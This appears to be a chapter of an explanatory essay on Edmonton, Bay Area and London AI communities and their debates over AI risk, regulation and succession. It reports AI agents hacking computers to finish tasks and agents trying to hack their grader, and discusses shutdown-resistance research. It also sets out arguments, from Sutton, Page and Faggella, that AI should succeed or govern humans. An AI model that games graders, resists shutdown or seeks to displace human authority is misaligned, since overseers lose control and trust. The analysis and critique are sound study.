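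By 2025 the argument had become more political. In May, Sutton told the Edmonton audience that pauses, safety requirements and limits on computing power were forms of central control. In September, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that certain organisations and people were exaggerating and stoking fear of AI because they benefited from it. His alternative is "decentralized cooperation", in which many agents, human and artificial, pursue different goals and work together when it suits them. He wrote in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, that the politics of AI "parallels the politics of people".

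The serious worry behind this is that an authority that decided who may train AI, and on how many chips, would have great power over an economy that depended on AI. It could abuse that power or make a mistake that everyone had to live with. The rules would probably burden small laboratories more than Google. People who fear that AI will concentrate power should take the point seriously even if they reject everything else Sutton says.

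The charge about fear is much weaker. Like Bengio's charge of motivated reasoning, it leaves open whether the opinion is correct. It also fits some of its targets badly. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, while Sutton has a company that builds agents. Fear isn't a bad reason to take a precaution, either. People install smoke alarms because they fear fire, and the alarms are worth having if the danger is real.

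The comparison with speech restrictions assumes that AIs are like citizens, which is the point in dispute. Requiring companies to test their products restricts the companies, not anyone's speech. Sutton also makes an exception for self-driving cars, presumably because a car with its own aims could kill someone. That exception makes the comparison harder for him to defend, since an agent that breaks into other people's computers seems more like such a car than like a citizen.

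Sutton's faith in cooperation is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast. Decentralised cooperation is a good model for a world of many AIs and people of roughly equal power. But he predicts that power will move steadily to the most intelligent, and he has not explained why they would keep cooperating with everyone else.

Oak Lab's work could make part of the dispute obsolete. Limits on computing power are practical only because today's largest models need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Oak Lab aims to build an advanced agent that can learn on 20 watts, with no separate training run, but it has not yet done so. If it succeeded, regulators would have no data centre to inspect and no set point at which to require tests. AI would then be decentralised, as Sutton wants, whether or not the agents were safe.

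### How far Edmonton agrees

There is little public record of what Sutton's colleagues think about succession. In one relevant sentence of the Alberta Plan, which they co-wrote, Bowling and Pilarski concede that the consequences of AI are hard to foresee and that people can abuse any powerful technology, but say they are "convinced" that more far-sighted intelligence "will overall be good for the world". Somebody could share this optimism about AI while wanting humans to stay in charge for ever.

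The last step of the plan, after Oak, concerns people. It is intelligence amplification, which means using what one agent learns to improve another's perception, action and thinking. Pilarski has worked on a version of this since 2014, with prosthetic limbs that learn from the people who wear them. Gallant (2026) reports in *Robotics researchers build on Edmonton's AI legacy* that a company to improve such limbs has now grown out of a university laboratory. An artificial arm that learns continually follows Edmonton's approach to AI fairly closely, yet its purpose is to do what its owner wants.

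Martha White, another reinforcement-learning researcher at Amii, has described a different future from Sutton's. Amii's *The Future of AI and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents her idea of "supportive AI", in which people make the important higher-level decisions and the AI handles lower-level ones and makes sense of complex information. She also co-founded RL Core, whose systems help run water treatment plants. White may have been thinking only of the next few years, so this doesn't prove that she rejects succession in the long run. But it does show that someone can work in reinforcement learning without imagining AIs as free individuals.

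Schaeffer's comments in Edify in 2018 were about funding and losing graduates to richer employers. The magazine's writer wrote that researchers scoffed at the idea of sentient AI overlords and that Sutton "stands alone from some of his colleagues" on the subject. The phrase is vague, but it gives little reason to think his whole department agreed with him.

Amii has given Sutton a platform without adopting his conclusions. He is its chief scientific advisor and has spoken repeatedly at its annual conference, and Patel thanked the institute for inviting him to Edmonton and lending him its studio. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, said in 2023 that Sutton's "obsession in life is understanding intelligence". Linke himself focuses on training. Amii leads the federal programme that offers free AI courses to Canadians, and when Linke explained it in an interview published in *Q&A* (Nichols, 2026),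 he spoke repeatedly of the "agency" of teachers, students and citizens.

Local business people have mostly worried about missing an opportunity. In 2018 Cory Janssen, a co-founder of the machine-learning company AltaML, complained that talented people came to Edmonton for the research and then left. He wanted the next DeepMind to be "home grown", and he and two partners set out to create 100 AI companies and projects by 2020. Nicole Janssen, who co-runs AltaML, called the 2023 statement on extinction "outlandish" and said that gloomy talk put Canadians off AI. She and Sutton both reject the warnings, but she does so because they discourage customers, which would matter just as much if AI never became more than a tool.

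Some investors hold views closer to Sutton's technical forecast. Alberta Enterprise Corporation, which invests provincial money in venture capital, has put US$10 million into a fund run by Flying Fish, a firm that works closely with Amii. Frank Chang, a co-founder of the firm, believes that superintelligence will emerge from reinforcement learning and generate knowledge beyond human capability, and he presented this as a reason to invest.

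## The San Francisco Bay Area

Investors in the San Francisco Bay Area have put far more money into superintelligence than Alberta has, and many of the people they pay to build it think it might kill everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. One of the first organisations to work on the risk of human extinction from AI is across the bay in Berkeley. Many of the area's venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, are south of the city, and some of them want governments not to regulate AI.

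The Bay Area's AI companies became known for scale, not for a single method like the neural networks that made Toronto's name. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago a handful of graphics chips could train a language model, whereas a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Universities can't pay for that. Anyone who wants to work on the most capable models, even to make them safer, therefore needs investors or a job at a company that has investors. This partly explains why people who fear AI and people who want it developed faster work in the same buildings.

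### From Yudkowsky to Anthropic

The Bay Area's safety movement began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who founded the Singularity Institute for AI in 2000 to speed the arrival of machines that could outdo people at any mental task. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the institute changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might wipe people out. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

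Yudkowsky thinks that a machine will not acquire human values just by becoming clever, and that nobody knows how to put them in. He also expects AI's abilities to grow very suddenly, which would leave no time to correct a mistake. Campos and Schiff illustrate such a jump with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in a few dozen hours went from playing Go badly to playing it better than the world champions. But Go has fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times, whereas a machine trying to get better at biology would have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky has nonetheless grown more pessimistic. In 2025 he and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for an international halt.

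Eliezer Yudkowsky also shaped how the AI safety movement talks. His essays are the core texts of LessWrong, a blog for "rationalists", who try to remove bias from their thinking. They value inconvenient truths and like to express their beliefs as numbers. In most workplaces it would be strange to tell a colleague that you put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent, but rationalists expect each other to have an estimate. The habit has spread to AI companies, which is one reason why warnings from the Bay Area sound more precise than current knowledge justifies.

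Much of the money came from effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave US$30 million to OpenAI, and its onetime chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board (Brownell, *Doom, Inc*, 2023). Now called Coefficient Giving, it has spent more than US$205 million since January 2024 on groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which it also funds. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that such abundant funding probably influences what junior academics choose to study.

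Stuart Russell gave the movement academic standing. He is a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. His main proposal is that machines should be unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two others, shows why that might help. Suppose a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the owner, U. If the robot acts without asking, it can expect the average value, E[U]. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits, and the owner permits only actions worth having, it can expect

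E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than the other two. Say the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of costing 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, because the owner prevents the bad outcome.

Such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, which in principle answers Hinton's worry that any agent with a task will resist being stopped. That reason weakens if the robot becomes sure of what its owner wants, or decides that the owner makes too many mistakes. Companies also do not train today's language models this way. Still, the idea spread beyond California. Bengio has called a book by Russell a turning point in his awareness of existential risk, so part of Montreal's concern came from Berkeley.

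OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now competing to build superintelligence, both grew out of distrust of an existing company, and both were funded in part by people who worried about extinction. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to be alone at the frontier. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, unhappy with its direction, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and donor to work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised US$124 million. The following year Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested about US$500 million from his companies, shortly before they collapsed.

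### A small world

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied this community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, using the idea of research culture that Knorr Cetina had applied to physicists and biologists. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions) have merged into one community that recruits members and produces knowledge through the same activities. The activities they examine are web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

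One example is an American computer science student who worries about the ethics of her field. She joins a student club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows related forums, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she uses the same forums to read papers on making the models safer. By then one community has influenced what she fears, where she works and which research she trusts.

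A true belief could also spread through recruitment and prizes, since physicists recruit students and give each other prizes too. It matters more whether outsiders can check the results, and Transformer reported some discouraging evidence on this. Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, because even a fast conference takes about three months. When Krueger, the Montreal professor who later called for a moratorium, asked why they avoided the usual venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Funders, company staff and the people who evaluate the companies are often friends, former colleagues or couples. Transformer's sources mostly thought that people handled these ties in good faith, but members of a closed circle can still mistake agreement for evidence.

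Saxenian found that Silicon Valley's engineers learned from competitors through informal talk, and the region's AI safety researchers closely resemble them. But Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture that a student can join from any campus with an internet connection. Its members still gather in the Bay Area, where its money and jobs are.

The philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her, are much more hostile. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle of ideologies behind the race for human-level AI. They argue that the bundle's values descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps its adherents evade accountability for harm to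 marginalised people. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test, instead of one system that is supposed to do everything.

Torres told Brownell that believers expect either "complete annihilation, or utopia". That describes much of the Bay Area, and it explains better than most accounts how one community could both long for superintelligence and dread it. But the TESCREAL label is less useful for telling people apart. Ozy Brennan asks in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether it is informative at all, and it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, and investors who want no restraints. Some of those accused of belonging also deny it. Bengio says he is not an effective altruist, and the Future of Life Institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, told Brownell that the institute had taken no money from Open Philanthropy since 2020.

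The history of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. Hinton reached his fear by comparing neural networks with brains, and whether he is right doesn't depend on what transhumanists believed in the 1990s. Similarly, someone who feared only extinction could support the proposal to stick to defined tasks without accepting the eugenics argument.

### Why people who fear AI build it

Amodei trained as a biologist and joined the field in 2014, hoping that AI would speed up the search for cures. He soon concluded that it was also dangerous and had to decide whether to work on it at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. He reasons that if several groups are going to build powerful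 AI anyway, it is better for one of them to be careful.

Amodei also expects a careful company to improve the others, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

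Whether the argument for a careful company works depends on how much that company speeds up the field. Suppose a careless company has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 10 per cent. If the careful company has an even chance of getting there first, the overall risk falls from 20 per cent to 15. But if its arrival makes both companies hurry, and hurrying raises their risks by half, to 30 and 15 per cent, the overall risk is 22.5 per cent, higher than it would have been without the careful company. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Amodei thinks that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", but he can't observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and he has an obvious interest in the answer.

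Anyone can also make this argument. OpenAI's founders used a version of it against Google, and Anthropic's founders used one against OpenAI, each time creating another competitor. Transformer calls the public form of the argument "safety-washing," in which company leaders warn of catastrophe, present themselves as the good guys, and conclude that they must build the dangerous thing before the bad guys do. Both cynical and sincere leaders could say this, so it is poor evidence of their motives. Sacrifices are better evidence, and Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, though it has remained at or near the front.

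### The warnings of September 2026

Some Anthropic researchers then made the building-first argument harder to defend. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. He added that executives speak more calmly to the press than they do in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

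*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also reports the common suspicion that such talk inflates the value of AI companies and invites rules that protect the leading ones. This may explain a chief executive's warnings before a share sale, but it is an odd explanation for Coxon's, since he had just given up his job. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, because researchers at one company read the same forums and hear the same fears from colleagues. They also see models that nobody outside has seen, so their alarm may rest on more than shared habits.

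Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, published his own warning three days after Coxon. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). In his account, less conscientious people will replace these researchers if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Amodei once offered this reasoning as a way to reduce the danger, but Benton thought it had become a trap.

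On 12 September Amodei himself asked the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which might advance faster than people could control it. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

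Amodei had thought that the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the dangers of superintelligence on the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive and hack, so researchers had something worth studying. His plan would place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, as regulators place supervisors in some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

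The columnist Parmy Olson criticized the plan in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026), noting Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the leading company set the pace of development. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt the leader least, because its competitors would have agreed not to catch up.

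Amodei partly answered this objection in November by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and some control over the overall pace of frontier AI development. He still opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan for superintelligence is directly relevant to that second reason.

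### The case for speed

Accelerationists in the Bay Area took their name partly to mock the effective altruists. In 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, helped start "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on social media under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Verdon and his followers regard the growth of intelligence as a continuation of what life and markets already do, and think top-down attempts to steer it will mostly do damage.

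Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, one of the region's largest venture capital firms, turned a similar mood into an argument that investors and politicians could use. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that AI is a tool made of mathematics and code, with no evolved drives, so it has no reason to want to kill anyone. He divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. Both groups had favoured banning alcohol in the United States, and he thought the bootleggers usually win. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, went further and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

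Later events have weakened the claim about drives. Hinton's argument depends only on an AI having a task and facing obstacles, not on it having evolved drives. AI agents have since attacked people's computers to finish their tasks.

The claim about profit is much stronger, and people who otherwise have little in common with Andreessen support it. Schneier and Sanders wrote in *AI Risks* that the rules Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were requesting in 2023 would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. But Andreessen's firm owns shares in start-ups, so it has its own reason to oppose those rules. A venture fund expects most of its investments to fail and relies on a few enormous successes. It can lose only what it invested, while a catastrophe would affect everyone, so speed looks better to investors than it might to others.

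Amodei accepts the argument that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. But with about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. An accelerationist has to reply that the risk is practically zero or that the extra year would not reduce it. The first reply has become harder to make. The second deserves an answer each time somebody proposes a delay, and in 2023 Amodei asked supporters of a pause whether the extra time would reduce the risk.

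Investors and safety advocates clashed most publicly in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. Two of the directors who removed him had links to organisations that effective altruists backed. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism'", according to Brownell. Some investors who did not share Andreessen's politics also wanted AI to advance quickly. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major donor to Democrats, said the answer was "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it".

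### California's bills and the 2026 elections

California was the first place where these camps had to take positions on a proposed law. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024, with safety groups among its sponsors. It would have covered models that cost more than US$100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or damage of at least US$500 million. The state could have sued developers that did not comply.

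Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared it would harm universities and models that anyone can download and change. Andrew Ng, who also teaches at Stanford and once compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, opposed it too. The region's academics were divided, as were its companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when a small model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous.

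Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires large frontier companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, rather than making them liable for bad safety practices, as SB 1047 would have done. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The largest fine is US$1 million per violation, a small sum for such companies.

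| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Money for the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it | US$20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Preferred federal or harmonised rules | Its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future |
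| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Objected to separate rules in each state | Helped to fund Leading the Future |

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than US$100 million, and it campaigns for a single, lighter national standard. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill similar to California's. Anthropic's gift, announced in February 2026, was about a fifth as large as those commitments. By then, a dispute within the Bay Area was helping to decide elections on the other side of the country.

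Business interests only partly explain these positions. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and would face similar costs under either bill, yet they disagreed about SB 1047. Their founders' different reasons for entering the business probably explain more of that disagreement than the companies' finances do.

### Who should inherit the future

People in the Bay Area were arguing about whether AI should succeed humans long before any AI was capable of it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute describes a late-night argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page at a party in the Napa Valley. Page held that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that people should let it go free. When Musk worried about what would happen to humans, Page called him a "specieist", someone who treats a form of life as inferior because it is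 made of silicon. Later accounts of the argument give dates from 2013 to 2015. Musk has often told the story as a reason for founding OpenAI. Page has said little about it, so the public knows his position mainly from people who disagreed with him.

Page's reported view is close to Sutton's in Edmonton, although neither man seems to have got it from the other. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, has tried to turn this view into a programme. *Wired* reported on a symposium called "Worthy Successor" that he held in June 2025 in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. He thinks the aim should be an intelligence so capable and so valuable in itself that a person would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. He wants such a being to be conscious and to keep developing. Most possible AIs would not meet that standard, so Faggella has a reason for caution that an accelerationist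 does not, and a person who welcomes succession in principle could still support a slowdown.

Rationalists, who did much to make superintelligence thinkable, have also produced some of the sharpest criticism of successionism, the belief that replacement by AI would be good, heroic or at least inevitable. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), published on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that this belief appeals to people who build AI because it relieves a painful conflict between their work and its dangers. It would therefore spread whether or not it was true, which gives builders a reason to be suspicious if they find themselves adopting it.

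Other LessWrong writers have criticized the reasoning itself. Some distinguish the view that AI should make the important decisions from the more radical view that a universe of AIs with no people in it could be better than ours. They compare such a universe to a forest replaced with plastic trees that score higher on greenness and birdsong. People cannot fully define what they value in a forest, so they would lose things that nobody had thought to measure. Defenders reply that this shows only that the plastic forest is a bad replacement, and that a truly better forest is easy to imagine. The reply has some force, but it leaves open who would judge whether the replacement was better, and no humans would be left to object after a complete succession.

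In November 2026 the milder view became a public dispute. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company slide from several years earlier, revealed in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball of OpenAI said that expecting a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that not everyone who expects it thinks it good.

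Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI once it was better at them, as with self-driving cars, and that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than the AI would.

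Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency, just as nobody should accept an autocrat because autocrats decide quickly. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, found the rivals closer than their rhetoric suggested. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of praising human control without changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026).

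The reported consensus comes from unnamed sources and concerns only some employees, so it can't show what Anthropic as a whole believes. But it fits the remark Teslo heard from an AI company employee in San Francisco.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a single car or drug, but it blurs when the tasks add up. An AI that ranks research proposals, another that sets a hospital's priorities and a third that drafts regulations are each completing a task, but together they would do much of what people mean by governing. Duvenaud and Kulveit had described that route to losing control. This handover of tasks has gone furthest inside the AI companies. Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Amodei wants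 people to keep supervising that work, because AI that builds its own successors without them could advance faster than anyone can control.

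## London

DeepMind, the company whose sale to Google had worried OpenAI's founders, started in London with the aim of building human-level AI. DeepMind's founders were worried about superintelligence before they had a product, and so were a group of philosophers in Oxford, an hour away by train. London, Oxford and Cambridge have exchanged so many people and ideas that it makes sense to treat them as one community. Since 2023 that community has included part of the British government, which employs researchers to test the most capable models.

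### Dopamine, Atari and a thesis on superintelligence

University College London opened its Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in 1998 with Hinton as the first director, though he returned to Toronto three years later. One of its founding members, Peter Dayan, had just helped show that Sutton's temporal-difference learning describes something that happens in brains. He and two colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that received juice shortly after a signal. At first the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the signal, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their firing dipped if no juice came. The δ in Sutton's formula behaves the same way. It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse.

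Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, encountered reinforcement learning and neuroscience side by side at University College London. He took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience there and then held a research fellowship partly at the Gatsby Unit, according to Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*. He met Shane Legg, a New Zealander, at the unit, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

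Legg had already written a thesis on superintelligence, though not in London. He wrote it in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, whom USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of his thesis defence, lists as his adviser. Hutter had described an ideal agent that learns to do as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Legg (2008), in *Machine super intelligence*, used the same mathematics to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π gets the score

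Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that would produce the environment. Simple environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. But the score gives meaning to the idea of a machine far more intelligent than any person.

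The definition also helps to explain why Legg thought such a machine could be dangerous. V counts whatever reward the designer has specified, so an agent could score highly while doing something terrible. Near the end of the thesis, Legg compared a superintelligent machine to "something approaching absolute power" and urged people to prepare, because doing so might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number one risk for this century". Legg, much like Sutton, thinks of intelligence as success in getting reward, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion about AI risk.

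DeepMind's first famous result combined Toronto's neural networks with Edmonton's reinforcement learning. Volodymyr Mnih, who had studied in both cities and written his doctorate under Hinton, led a team that trained a program to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. By 2015 the program had learned 49 games, and on more than half of them it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score.

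DeepMind's first large investment came from California. Hassabis and Legg were introduced to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, at a 2010 conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and his fund then backed them. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, also lists Musk and Tallinn among DeepMind's owners. Musk had told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge, and Hassabis replied that AI could follow people there. Musk invested soon afterwards and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology. These people funded DeepMind partly because they were afraid of what it was building, and investors in Anthropic had the same motive a decade later.

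### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about US$400 million, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, although some reports gave a higher price. DeepMind's founders made the sale conditional on an AI ethics board. Musk hosted a meeting of the board in 2015, a few months before he helped found a competitor. The board, whose membership Google never published, did not become a lasting check on the company.

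DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Californian AI group, Google Brain. The founders had foreseen the conflict between safety and a parent company's interests, and their bargaining power was greatest just before they sold. They still got a promise that no outsider could enforce, which is a reason to be wary of voluntary commitments even from people who mean them.

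### The philosophers

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its first funder, the technology writer James Martin, wanted research on what he regarded as a make-or-break century. Unlike the Canadian funders of Hinton and Sutton, he was funding a subject that already included catastrophe. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts Martin's initial support at £1.3 million over six years. In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they often took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy, the Bay Area funder, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although university hiring limits left much of the second grant unspent.

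Oxford and California influenced each other. In 2006 FHI helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, from which LessWrong later grew. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Hassabis presented at FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, where an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* circulated. The book began as one chapter of a larger work on existential risk, and Sandberg recalls that chapter "getting out of hand".

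Two of its claims now seem so familiar that people forget where they came from. The orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky also holds, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to seek power. Hinton's argument about subgoals rests on this second claim, so the most famous warning from Toronto is based partly on work from Oxford, whatever first alarmed Hinton.

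FHI also worked with DeepMind on technical problems. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches it off and brings it in. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings little reward, and stay indoors even in good weather. The occasional interruptions would then have unintentionally changed what it tries to do. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one common method, Q-learning, avoids the problem because it judges an action by the best thing the agent could do next, not by what a person forced it to do. The result covers what agents learn from interruptions, but does little to address what a language model might learn from training on thousands of stories in which machines resist being switched off.

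Another FHI paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Disaster usually becomes more likely when there are more teams and more hostility between them. It also usually becomes more likely when teams know about each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take fewer precautions, while a team that doesn't know may not. The model counts against Amodei's hope that adding another careful company improves the odds, although it leaves out his claim that companies copy each other's safety practices.

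Unlike colleagues at FHI who thought of AI in terms of agents, Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that companies could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised services, without building a single system with its own goals. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal is based on a similar intuition.

At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Price and Tallinn had met in a taxi in Copenhagen, where Tallinn said he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the centre's first executive director. In 2016 Cambridge also opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where some researchers have tried to connect concerns about present harms with concerns about future ones,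 which Montreal's critics saw as competing.

FHI's researchers gave evidence to Parliament, and several junior ones worked in government on secondment. Boris Johnson quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, in a speech to the United Nations. Allan Dafoe, who started FHI's AI governance programme, moved to DeepMind to work on the same subject. By the time ChatGPT appeared, British officials could consult people who had studied loss of control over AI for years.

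Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the closing statement referred to "administrative headwinds". The faculty's own account may differ.

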